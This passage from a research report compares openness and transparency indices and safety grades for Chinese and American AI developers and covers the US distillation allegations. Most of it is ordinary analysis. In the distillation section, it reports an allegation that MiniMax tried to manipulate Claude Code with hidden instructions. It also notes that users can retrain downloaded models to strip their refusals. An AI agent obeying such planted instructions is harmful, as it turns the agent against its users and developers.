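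The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its Openness Index in December 2025. It awards up to six points each for a model's weights, its data, and its methods and training code, then converts the total out of 18 to a scale from 0 to 100. The company scores each item from 0 to 3 and averages the data scores for pre-training and post-training.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes instead of scoring them. According to LF AI & Data's *The MOF in a Nutshell*, Class III requires the architecture, the parameters and basic documentation, all under open licences. The Generative AI Commons, the group behind the framework, says Class II adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, along with the evaluation data. It says Class I also requires a research paper, the datasets, the code that prepared them and copies of the weights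 saved during training.

| | European Open Source AI Index | Artificial Analysis Openness Index | Model Openness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Position in a list | 0 to 100 | Class III, II or I |
| Partial release | Counts in part | 0 to 3 points per item | Does not count towards a higher class |
| Weights | 2 of 12 criteria | 3 of 18 points | Class III |
| Licence | 1 criterion | 3 points for the weights, 3 for the data | Open licence for every component |
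| Training code | 1 criterion | 3 points | Class II |
| Training data | 2 criteria | 3 points | Class I |
| Methods and other documentation | 6 criteria | 3 points | Some in every class |

A company that releases weights under a permissive licence and discloses nothing else gets a third of the points on Artificial Analysis' index. Documentation makes up half of the European index's criteria, so a good technical report helps more on that index. Under the Model Openness Framework, a developer that published all its training data but no training code would stay in Class III.

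### The European ranking

The table shows selected positions from the European Open Source AI Index of 27 August 2026, which has 123 entries. The list leaves out closed models such as Claude and GPT-5.

| Position | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | YuLan-Mini | Renmin University, China |
| 4 | OLMo 3 | Ai2, US |
| 57 | Hunyuan-7B | Tencent, China |
| 61 | GPT OSS | OpenAI, US |
| 66 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek, China |
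| 71 | Granite 4.0 | IBM, US |
| 74 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek, China |
| 82 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China |
| 86 | Llama 4 | Meta, US |
| 88 | GLM-5 | Z.ai (Zhipu), China |
| 114 | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax, China |
| 118 | Qwen | Alibaba, China |
| 122 | Grok 2 | xAI, US |

Small differences in position mean little. Long stretches of the list run in reverse alphabetical order, presumably because the models in them have equal scores. Kimi K2.5 is in one such stretch, from Starling in 77th place to Bielik in 85th, so it may have the same score as every other model in that range.

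Moonshot disclosed more about Kimi K2.5 than MiniMax did about MiniMax-M2.5. Neither company documented its training data or released its training code. But Moonshot published a paper that describes the architecture in enough detail to satisfy the reviewers, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry. The index's *Minimax-M2.5* entry lists no paper on that model, and the reviewers were not sure which base model MiniMax had started from.

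The list ranks individual models, so one model's position can be a poor guide to its developer. MiniMax also has a research model, SynLogic, in 46th place, and Alibaba has Marco in 68th. The low position of Alibaba's Qwen needs particular caution because the list gives its base model as "unspecified" and does not identify the version the reviewers assessed. The position may not apply to Qwen 3, the model in the FMTI.

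The list has no entry for Baidu, which used to keep its models closed but has released the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). The list is also missing the strongest current open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 highest, followed by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

Individual entries can be out of date too. In December 2025, the European Open Source AI Index still listed DeepSeek R1 as having no peer-reviewed paper, three months after *Nature* had published one.

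### Scores from Artificial Analysis

No Chinese developer has a model among the fifteen most open on the current leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. OLMo 3 scores 89, losing marks only for its data licence, which requires users to credit Ai2. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast are at the bottom with 6, equivalent to one point out of 18. Software developers can use closed models like these through an online service that hides some of the text the models generate.

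Artificial Analysis uses several Chinese models as examples in its scoring rules. The minimum scores in this table are based on the points given in those examples and on the models' licences. Any points for data or training code would raise these scores.

| Model | Weights (3) | Licence (3) | Description of methods (3) | Minimum score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 50 |
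| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 44 |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 39 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 39 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 3 | 1 | 0 or more | 22 |

Licences explain part of the spread in scores. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai use the standard MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, and each gets three points. Moonshot gets one point because its modified MIT licence requires attribution. Meta also gets one point for Llama 4.

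DeepSeek V3.2 gets no points for data on Artificial Analysis's openness index. A later DeepSeek model card says the pre-training data consists of public information from the internet and datasets licensed from other companies. That would probably not change the score, because Artificial Analysis requires developers to name specific sources. If V3.2 also gets nothing for training code, its final score is 44, about half of OLMo's.

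Z.ai's drop from three points for methods to one probably reflects its documentation for GLM-4.6 more than a new policy of secrecy. Artificial Analysis scores an update only on what the developer discloses about the new version, although the developer can state which parts have not changed. The rule is sensible because readers cannot otherwise know whether an old paper still applies, but it penalises companies that release frequent updates with short announcements.

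The two indices can differ in how they rate the same documents. Artificial Analysis gives GLM-4.5 full marks for disclosing its methods, the same score as OLMo 3. The October 2025 *GLM* entry in the European Open Source AI Index lists a paper on the same model but records "no hardware architecture information". The hardware architecture criterion is unclear because its definition refers to the hardware used in training, while the evidence listed for DeepSeek R1 concerns the model's design.

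The Model Openness Framework draws fewer distinctions. DeepSeek V3.2 would probably qualify for Class III, since it has public weights, a technical report and a permissive licence, but it could not reach Class II without public training code. IBM places its Granite models in Class III too. Models from IBM, which has the highest FMTI score ever, and DeepSeek, which scored 32, would therefore probably share the lowest class.

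### One Qwen model on two indices

Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder, a programming model in the Qwen 3 family, in July 2025. The table compares the findings in the European Open Source AI Index's *Qwen-Coder* entry with the points the model should get under Artificial Analysis' rules.

| Criterion | European finding | Artificial Analysis points |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the final model | Available | 3 of 3 |
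| Weights of the base model | Not available | No separate item |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | 3 of 3 |
| Data for the base model | Not documented | 0 |
| Data for the final model | Not documented | 0 |
| Training code | Sparse, with some examples for fine-tuning | 0 or 1 of 3 |
| Documentation of the code | Fairly good | No separate item |
| Hardware architecture | No description | Part of the next item |
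| Preprint (a paper before peer review) | Available | 1 of 3 for description of methods |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None | No separate item |
| Model card | Mostly instructions for use | No separate item |
| Datasheet describing the data | None | No separate item |

Qwen3-Coder should get 7 or 8 out of 18 points on Artificial Analysis' index, for a score of 39 or 44 out of 100. Six of those points would come from the weights and their licence, where the model matches OLMo.

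In its European index entry, Qwen3-Coder appears to fully meet three of the twelve criteria and partly meet three others. The entry shows nothing for the remaining six. If all criteria count equally and partly met ones count half, the model meets about 38% of the standard, which is close to its score from Artificial Analysis.

Qwen3-Coder's rank would still differ greatly between the two indices, because they compare it with different models. Artificial Analysis includes closed models such as o3, which scores 6 points to Qwen3-Coder's 39. Almost every model on the European list has downloadable weights, so having them gives Qwen3-Coder no advantage there. The same Qwen model may therefore rank among the more open models in one index and near the bottom of the other, even with similar scores.

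The indices' largest disagreement over open weights is whether they must include the base model, which is the model before post-training. Researchers need it to study what post-training changed, and other developers may prefer it as a starting point. The European Open Source AI Index scores the base model separately, so Alibaba meets one of the index's two criteria for weights, while Artificial Analysis gives Alibaba full marks. Alibaba had released the base model for an earlier reasoning model, according to the European index's *QwQ-32B* entry. DeepSeek released both the base and post-trained weights for R1.

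OLMo's openness takes little interpretation to assess. Its entry in the European Open Source AI Index links to both sets of weights, the training code, the data for pre-training and later stages, and datasheets for those datasets.

### Is an open-weight model open source?

Many people call any model with downloadable weights open source. DeepSeek has described itself as "part of the open-source community", and Linux Foundation Europe treated its models as an open source success. The Open Source Initiative's stricter definition also covers training code and data.

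The case for using the term more loosely rests on what people can do with the model. Under the MIT licence, a business can run DeepSeek V3.2 on its own servers, change it, and sell a product built on it without asking DeepSeek. It can also keep using the model if DeepSeek closes its service or raises its prices. These are much the same practical freedoms that made open source software popular.

Openness also benefits other developers. Skywork-OR1, 15th on the European list, builds on a model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on R1's answers. Skywork could not have done this with a closed model. Linux Foundation Europe's *Open Source AI* argues that DeepSeek made clever engineering matter more relative to massive investment, and that Europe could lead if it commits to open source.

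DeepSeek has released some code too. In early 2025, it announced it would publish five code repositories from its online service. ITPro's *‘Awesome for the community’* cites experts who said this put the company ahead of its competitors on transparency. The code can help others run large models efficiently, but it is not the complete code and data needed to train R1.

Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) conclude that DeepSeek is "at best 'open weights', not open source". A programmer can read the source code of ordinary software to see why it behaves as it does, then change and rebuild it, but nobody can read a model's weights this way. Without the data and training code, outsiders cannot rebuild DeepSeek's R1 model or check whether benchmark questions were in its training text.

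They found DeepSeek's technical reports more detailed than those of several rivals, but had doubts about its licences. At the time, the company released some code under the MIT licence and weights under its own licence. The European entry on R1 also lists two licences, a separate one for the base model and an MIT licence for R1. DeepSeek has since simplified its licensing, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V3.2* page lists a plain MIT licence for that model.

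The missing data is harder to dismiss. The Open Data Institute (ODI) examined 22 models, including some that their developers called open source, and found that only five providers were highly transparent about their data. Developers outside China also withhold data. Liesenfeld (2025) accused the French company Mistral of "open-washing", or presenting a product as more open than it is, for releasing Mistral 3's weights but not its data.

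A developer may have good reasons to withhold data. Artificial Analysis mentions competition, safety and legal compliance, and adds that some data may be suitable for training but not for publication. Medical records are one example. These reasons justify keeping a dataset private, but they are a weak excuse for describing it only as public and licensed data. The Open Source Initiative already accepts detailed information about private data in place of the data itself.

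The "open source" label can also have legal consequences, since the EU's AI Act treats open source systems differently from others. "Open weights" is the better term for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models because it tells people exactly what they can download. The weights may be enough for a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers, but a researcher who wants to trace a model's errors to its training text needs much more.

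### What openness indices leave out

A model's openness ranking can reveal little about the rest of its developer's disclosures. IBM's Granite 4.0 ranks five places below DeepSeek R1 on the European list, but IBM scored 95 on the FMTI with Granite 3.3, while DeepSeek scored 32. AI21 Labs came third on the FMTI with 66, but its Jamba model ranks 87th on the European list. The two indices cover different model versions and use different criteria. IBM earned many of its FMTI points for subjects that no openness index scores, such as energy use and the company's procedures after release.

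Most of the FMTI's 36 downstream indicators have no counterpart in these indices. None of the three has an item for the number of users, the countries they live in, or how a company reports incidents and enforces its rules. A developer could release everything required for Class I without disclosing any of this information.

Labour gets slightly more attention, but only indirectly. The European criterion for datasheets follows a template by Gebru and colleagues, *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). A developer that completed the template properly would disclose who collected its data and how much they were paid. The European reviewers found no datasheet for DeepSeek R1 or Qwen3-Coder.

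## Why do transparency scores and safety grades rank the companies differently?

Seven companies appear in both the 2025 FMTI and the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the top three places in both, but DeepSeek ranks fourth for transparency and sixth for safety, while xAI ranks last for transparency and fourth for safety. DeepSeek earned most of its FMTI points for describing how it built and released its model, which the safety index does not grade.

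### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, intends its index to offset the competitive pressure to put profit before safety. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the Winter 2025 edition on 2 December, the same month as the FMTI. The latest edition, Summer 2026, came out in July.

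For the winter edition, the institute's staff collected company documents, research papers, news reports and results from safety benchmarks. They also sent each company 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. They sorted the evidence under 35 indicators in six domains, and reviewers gave each company a letter grade for each domain they assessed. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them across reviewers and then across domains.

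Reviewers grade each domain without scoring its individual indicators, and they decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. Every domain counts for a sixth of the total, so the four indicators on existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) count as much as the ten on information sharing. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Readers therefore can't trace a safety grade to specific documents the way they can trace each of DeepSeek's 32 FMTI points.

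### The three Chinese developers

This table shows how the grades changed from Winter 2025 to Summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

| Domain | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D → F | D → F | D+ → F |
| Current harms | D+ → D- | D+ → C- | D → C- |
| Safety frameworks | F → F | F → D- | D- → D- |
| Existential safety | F → F | F → F | F → F |
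| Governance and accountability | D → F | D+ → D- | D → F |
| Information sharing | C- → D- | D+ → D | C- → D |
| Overall grade | D → F | D- → D- | D → D- |
| Overall score | 1.02 → 0.47 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 1.12 → 0.88 |

Z.ai has the highest score of the three in both editions, although it led Alibaba by only 0.01 in the summer. It is the only one of them that answered the survey. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute named it as the only company that let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. Z.ai has no FMTI score because it never replied to Stanford's invitation.

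DeepSeek's score more than halved in about seven months. The institute does not explain the drop, but changes to the index may account for some of it. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms domain. DeepSeek disclosed no whistleblowing policy for either edition, yet its governance grade fell from D to F. In the summer, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of the company retaliating against whistleblowers.

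The evidence for the summer grades ends on 3 June 2026, six months before DeepSeek published its policy on systemic risks. The institute had recommended that DeepSeek publish a full safety framework, so the policy could well raise its F in that domain. But the reviewers criticised American companies for safety commitments that depend on what competitors do, and DeepSeek's risk tiers have a similar weakness.

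DeepSeek may not get a grade in the next edition. It had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies in April 2026, but the institute kept it for "one additional iteration" because the company was still investing in research.

### How closely the rankings agree

The table compares the FMTI with the winter safety index, which is the closest to it in date, and ranks only the seven companies that appear in both.

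| Company | FMTI score | FMTI rank | Safety score | Safety rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.08 | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.31 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 1.02 | 6 | -2 | 4 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.98 | 7 | -1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 7 | 1.17 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | | | | | 16 |

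Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders match. It is 1 when they are identical, -1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* companies without ties:

correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

= 1 − (6 × 16) ÷ (7 × 48) ≈ 0.71

Seven companies are too few to show much, even though the two rankings appear to agree fairly strongly. Of the 5,040 possible orderings, 222 give a correlation at least this high, so unrelated rankings would produce one about 4% of the time. Including equally strong negative correlations raises the figure to about 9%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

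The agreement also comes almost entirely from the three leaders. Among the other four companies, the correlation is -0.4, so the two indices tend to rank them in opposite order. But four companies are far too few to draw any conclusion from that number. Their safety scores span only 0.19, less than the step from a D to a D+, and DeepSeek and Meta are one point apart on the FMTI.

xAI accounts for most of the disagreement. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.89. Using the summer safety scores for the same seven companies gives 0.75, but the outlier is then DeepSeek, which falls to last place. Adding Mistral, which the institute graded for the first time in the summer, gives 0.79. These later comparisons set 2025 transparency scores against 2026 safety grades, so they mix differences between the indices with changes at the companies.

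Even in December 2025, the two indices often assessed different models. Both used R1 for DeepSeek, but the institute used Qwen3-Max for Alibaba and Grok 4 for xAI, while Stanford used Qwen 3 and Grok 3.

### Which criteria match

By a generous count, 19 of the 35 indicators in the winter safety index have at least a partial counterpart in the FMTI. The main difference is that a company can earn an FMTI point just by disclosing the required information, while the safety reviewers also judge what it disclosed.

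| Subject | What earns an FMTI point | What the safety reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Stating them, or saying there are none | Whether they are measurable and trigger a response |
| Outside testing | Naming the testers and their terms, or saying there were none | Whether testers are independent and have meaningful access |
| Whistleblowers | A published protection policy | The policy's content and quality, and how the company treats people who speak up |
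| Rewards for finding flaws | The terms, or a statement that there are none | Whether rewards cover the model's behaviour |
| System prompt | The default instructions for one channel | The prompts in deployed products, with their history and rationale |
| Detecting AI output | A description of the methods | Whether the output carries detectable marks |

The two standards can differ widely on risk thresholds. Meta and xAI have both published safety frameworks with thresholds, and both got a D+ for them in the winter. Reviewers thought Meta had set the trigger for action too high, and they criticised xAI because its thresholds did not clearly affect decisions about releasing models. On the FMTI, a company can get the threshold point by clearly describing a weak policy, or by admitting that it has none.

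Such admissions could make the two rankings differ more. DeepSeek and Alibaba each missed up to eleven FMTI points that they could have earned this way. For example, a statement from DeepSeek that nobody outside the company tested R1 would have helped customers and earned a point, but it would have done little for the company's safety grade.

The reviewers can also consider a company's record on whistleblowing. In the winter, they gave Alibaba a D+ for governance, the best grade outside the top three. The company had no public whistleblowing policy, but its code of ethics indicated that employees had channels for raising concerns. In the summer, the reviewers cited Alibaba's retaliation against someone who had reported a sexual assault, and the grade fell to D-. A published policy would have earned the FMTI point regardless of how Alibaba handled that case.

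The other 16 safety indicators have no real counterpart. Four use benchmark results, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or stays honest under pressure. One covers experiments on whether AI makes people better at causing harm. Others cover the quality of a company's plan for controlling very advanced AI, its safety research, and its lobbying.

Two of the 16 give companies credit for taking part in the institute's own projects, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Reviewers acknowledged Z.ai's leadership for endorsing the statement. A company could have good reasons to disagree with it and still manage its risks well, so this credit measures agreement with the institute as much as safety.

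### Points that count only for transparency

About four fifths of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's FMTI points are for subjects that have no indicator in the safety index.

| What the FMTI points are for | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Related safety indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, compute and methods | 11 | 6 | None |
| Size, architecture, parent models and agent protocols | 4 | 4 | None |
| Targeted skills and benchmark results | 2 | 2 | None |
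| Release documents, such as change logs | 5 | 5 | None |
| Visible reasoning and rules for users | 4 | 4 | None |
| Open weights | 1 | 1 | Support for outside research |
| Risks and protections | 2 | 2 | Safety frameworks |
| System prompt and intended traits | 2 | 1 | System prompt and behaviour specification |
| Commitments to governments | 1 | 1 | Voluntary commitments |
| Total | 32 | 26 | |
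| No related indicator | 26 | 21 | |

DeepSeek earned a transparency point for disclosing that it trained R1's base model on 2,048 H800 processors, but a safety reviewer can learn little from this about whether R1 will help someone plan an attack. Knowing that a model has 671 billion parameters likewise helps people run it, but doesn't show whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities.

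Training compute and training data are relevant to safety. Regulators use compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and researchers need to know about the data to work out why a model behaves badly. But the institute asks how companies manage risk, and a company can describe its training in detail without managing the risks.

This also explains why DeepSeek leads Alibaba by six points on the FMTI but by only 0.04 on the winter safety index. Five of the six points are for training data and compute.

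Even when an FMTI point has a related indicator in the safety index, the same disclosure does not always earn a company credit there. DeepSeek and Alibaba both have the FMTI point for a system prompt, and DeepSeek has another for the traits it wants R1 to show. But in the summer safety index, the institute found that neither company disclosed its system prompts or a behaviour specification, a document setting out how a model should act in different situations. Stanford accepted the one-sentence prompt in DeepSeek's developer documentation, but the institute evidently did not.

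xAI is the opposite case. It earned a single upstream point on the FMTI, but in the winter it had a published safety framework, answered the institute's survey, and had a chief executive, Elon Musk, who often spoke about extreme risks. Its two best domains were information sharing and safety frameworks. Its models had the worst results: xAI got an F for current harms, the lowest grade of any company. Its fourth place is therefore poor evidence that its models were safer than DeepSeek's.

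The safety frameworks domain alone determines the order of these companies. Without it, DeepSeek and Alibaba both score higher than Meta. The averages across the other five winter domains are 1.11 for DeepSeek and xAI, 1.06 for Alibaba, and 0.99 for Meta.

### Open weights as a safety question

The FMTI treats open weights as a disclosure. Wan and colleagues give a company the point if anyone can download its model, whether or not the release was wise. The safety index has no separate indicator for open weights, and its reviewers had mixed views of them.

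In the winter edition, the institute counted releasing a model's weights as support for outside safety research. Someone who studies how a model represents a lie internally needs the weights, because a chatbot shows only its answers. Researchers who have their own copy can also test the model without asking permission, and the developer cannot cut off their access if it dislikes the results. This matters more for DeepSeek than for most companies, because its terms forbid people from probing its online service for flaws.

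Two reviewers doubted that releasing the weights of frontier models does more good than harm. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies if it later finds a dangerous ability, and users can retrain them to remove the model's refusals. One winter indicator covers whether companies prevent such retraining from disabling their safeguards, which is much easier for a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. The institute also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. It gave DeepSeek no such advice, although anyone can download R1 too.

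The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because both the benefits and the risks of releasing a model openly depend on the model. If equally capable models are already available to download, one more adds little danger, and perhaps little research value either. A model with abilities that no other open model has poses the greatest risk, but it is also the one outsiders would learn the most from studying. A sensible safety grade would depend on whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, including without the filters that protect the developer's own service.

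Open weights seem to have made little difference to DeepSeek's grade. The indicator on support for outside research is in the existential safety domain, where DeepSeek averaged 0.00 in the winter. That average requires an F from every reviewer, so any credit for the weights was too small to raise any reviewer's grade to a D-.

The indices also differ on the theft of model weights. The institute says it cannot grade how well companies protect their weights because they rarely publish this information. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the thirteen companies they assessed disclosed protective measures, some for the first time in response to the FMTI. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. For an open-weight model, theft matters mainly before release, when a thief could get a copy that the developer had not finished testing.

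### Do both indices penalise the same missing documents?

Several gaps lowered DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scores on both indices. In 2025 neither company had published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and neither had published risk test results when it released its flagship model. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, because it relies mainly on public information. A company that tests its models thoroughly in private may therefore look much like one that doesn't test them.

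The FMTI scores on these subjects support this explanation. The index has 17 indicators on risks, mitigations in the model and monitoring after release. On these alone, OpenAI has 12 points, Anthropic 11, Google 6, Meta 3, DeepSeek 2, and Alibaba and xAI none. OpenAI moves ahead of Google, and Meta moves ahead of DeepSeek, as in the safety index. The correlation with the winter safety scores rises from 0.71 to 0.81. xAI remains the main exception, possibly because Stanford gathered its evidence months before the institute did and assessed an older model.

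Taking part also seems to matter on both indices. In the winter, the five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, and in the summer a different set of five did the same. Meta answered only in the summer and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the summer survey either.

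Answering the safety survey can raise a company's grade because it gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. But these changes probably had other causes too. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, and the reviewers marked xAI down over reports that people had used its Grok models to make sexual images of others, including minors. Of the seven companies in both December 2025 indices, only DeepSeek and Alibaba neither wrote an FMTI report nor answered the safety survey.

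The domain scores are harder to explain by missing documents alone. The table compares the seven companies' scores in each winter domain with their total FMTI scores. Tied companies share the average of their ranks.

| Safety domain | Rank correlation with the FMTI |
|---|---|
| Current harms | 0.96 |
| Safety frameworks | 0.76 |
| Risk assessment | 0.73 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 |
| Governance and accountability | 0.71 |
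| Information sharing | 0.71 |

Missing documents don't seem to be the main reason for the agreement. If they were, information sharing should match the FMTI best, but it is tied for the weakest match, partly because it also covers lobbying and what executives say about AI risk. Current harms, which depends mostly on how models perform in tests, is the best match, with only Meta and Alibaba swapping places.

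The high correlation doesn't show that transparent companies make safer models. It depends heavily on xAI, which is last in both orders, and one unusually good match among six domains could be luck. In the summer grades, test results and documentation also ranked some companies differently. Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C- for current harms, three steps above Meta's D-, but an F for risk assessment, where Meta got a D+. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results better than expected, even though it had published little about its own risk testing.

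Another difference comes from Chinese law, which since 2025 has included a binding national standard requiring companies to label AI-generated content, both visibly and with hidden marks. The winter reviewers commended Chinese companies for this labeling, although the law required it. In the summer, the institute said that the ratings of all three largely reflected Chinese regulation "rather than independent safety leadership". But it found no binding national rules that explicitly address frontier risks such as AI-assisted weapons development.

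On the FMTI, DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored 0 for ways to detect their models' output. The law may require them to mark that output, but Stanford's scorers can give the point only if a company describes how to detect it. A short public explanation of the marks would probably be enough to earn the point.

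## Why publish methods but not data, labour or use?

When DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their training methods, they mostly describe their own work. Information about data, labour and use also concerns authors, workers, customers and rival developers, some of whom could object or sue. Companies rarely explain what they leave out, so most of the evidence about their motives is indirect. It points mainly to legal and commercial risks that American companies also face. Chinese developers face an additional risk from the dispute over distillation, and Chinese law requires them to give regulators some information that they do not have to make public.

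### What the companies gain from papers

DeepSeek says on its page about how its models work that it publishes technical reports as references for researchers and to help the public understand the models. Such reports also have a commercial use, because a business deciding whether to build on an open-weight model wants to know what its developer trained it to do. Stanford HAI found that Chinese developers are trying various ways to turn the popularity of their open-weight models into revenue, although it is uncertain whether these will work in the long run. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing to customers who want to run Qwen.

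Publishing papers may also help developers recruit, because many researchers want to publish under their own names. DeepSeek and Alibaba credit long lists of contributors. But DeepSeek does not mention recruitment on its page, so the evidence for this motive is circumstantial.

An open-weight developer also gives away less than a closed one by publishing its methods, since anyone who downloads the model can already see its architecture. A rival can still copy the training recipe, but needs its own data, processors and engineers to use it.

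None of these benefits requires a developer to name its datasets or its annotators' employer. A programmer can test whether Qwen 3 writes good code without knowing which books Alibaba used. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects companies are most secretive about. They suggest the large American developers want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one.

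### Copyright

A developer that names a collection of books makes it much easier for authors to find out whether it used their work. The financial risk is considerable. Anthropic settled one case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for 1.5 billion dollars. DeepSeek mentions e-books but doesn't name a collection, which gives authors little to act on.

Chinese developers also have legal duties at home under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which require them to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. The final version dropped a draft clause that made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data's sources (Library of Congress, 2023), but the remaining duties still give companies reason to be careful about what they admit about their training data.

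Copyright is a good explanation for the missing names of datasets and suppliers, but a poor one for the missing proportions of languages and subjects, because Alibaba could publish the percentages without identifying a single book. Commercial secrecy is a better explanation for withholding them. Alibaba chose its data mixture by testing alternatives on small models, and a competitor could save money by copying the result.

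Neither explanation accounts for the lack of information about labour. A rival would learn little of technical value from an annotator's hourly wage. The companies may fear criticism, have confidentiality agreements with suppliers, or not have collected the information, but there is no direct evidence for any of these reasons.

### Export controls

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models. A Chinese company that names the chips it used may therefore face questions about how it obtained them. This could explain why Alibaba did not name the hardware it used for Qwen 3.

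But DeepSeek published the type and number of its processors and how long it used them. *How DeepSeek Did It* summarises a later account in which Chenggang Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek gave more detail about the hardware and software choices behind V3 and R1. DeepSeek stood to gain from this openness, because naming processors made for the Chinese market supported its claim to have built a competitive model with limited resources.

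The controls can therefore encourage disclosure as well as discourage it. A company that trained on restricted chips would have a strong reason to hide it, but Alibaba's silence is not evidence that it used them. American developers can buy Nvidia's best chips freely, and all but IBM and Writer also disclose little about their compute.

### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models without permission. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The White House made its own accusation in April, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of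 "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) named six companies in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives the allegations against each:

| Company | What the agencies allege | When |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Since late 2024 |
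| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT | From mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen | Late 2025 |
| StepFun | Taking reasoning and coding abilities | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | By mid-2026 |
| MiniMax | Extracting reasoning and training data, and trying to manipulate Claude Code with hidden instructions | No date given |

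The agencies described fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries that hid where requests came from. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it obtained this way. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

The agencies recognise distillation as a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

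China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that companies around the world use, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and accused the US of double standards. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese companies. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also rejected the claims, in the words quoted in the title.

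In its reply, the commerce ministry defends distillation in general more than it answers the specific allegations. If American companies distil openly released Chinese models, that shows the technique is normal but doesn't address the claim that Chinese companies used fake accounts to get around restrictions.

For a Chinese developer, naming an American model as a source of training data could now amount to an admission. It might also provide evidence for sanctions, which Xinhua says the US has threatened repeatedly this year. Developers therefore have a strong reason not to disclose any such source.

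The dispute also raises a question about one of DeepSeek's FMTI points, which it earned by naming the models that generated its synthetic data, all of them its own. The agencies allege campaigns from late 2024, shortly before R1's release in January 2025. If DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on a large amount of rivals' output from those campaigns, its list was incomplete. Its researchers have said that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The public evidence does not settle whether the list was complete, and the FMTI scorers assess what a company discloses without auditing its training data. The allegation against Alibaba concerns late 2025, months after Qwen 3's release, so it gives no reason to doubt that model's list.

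### What American companies withhold too

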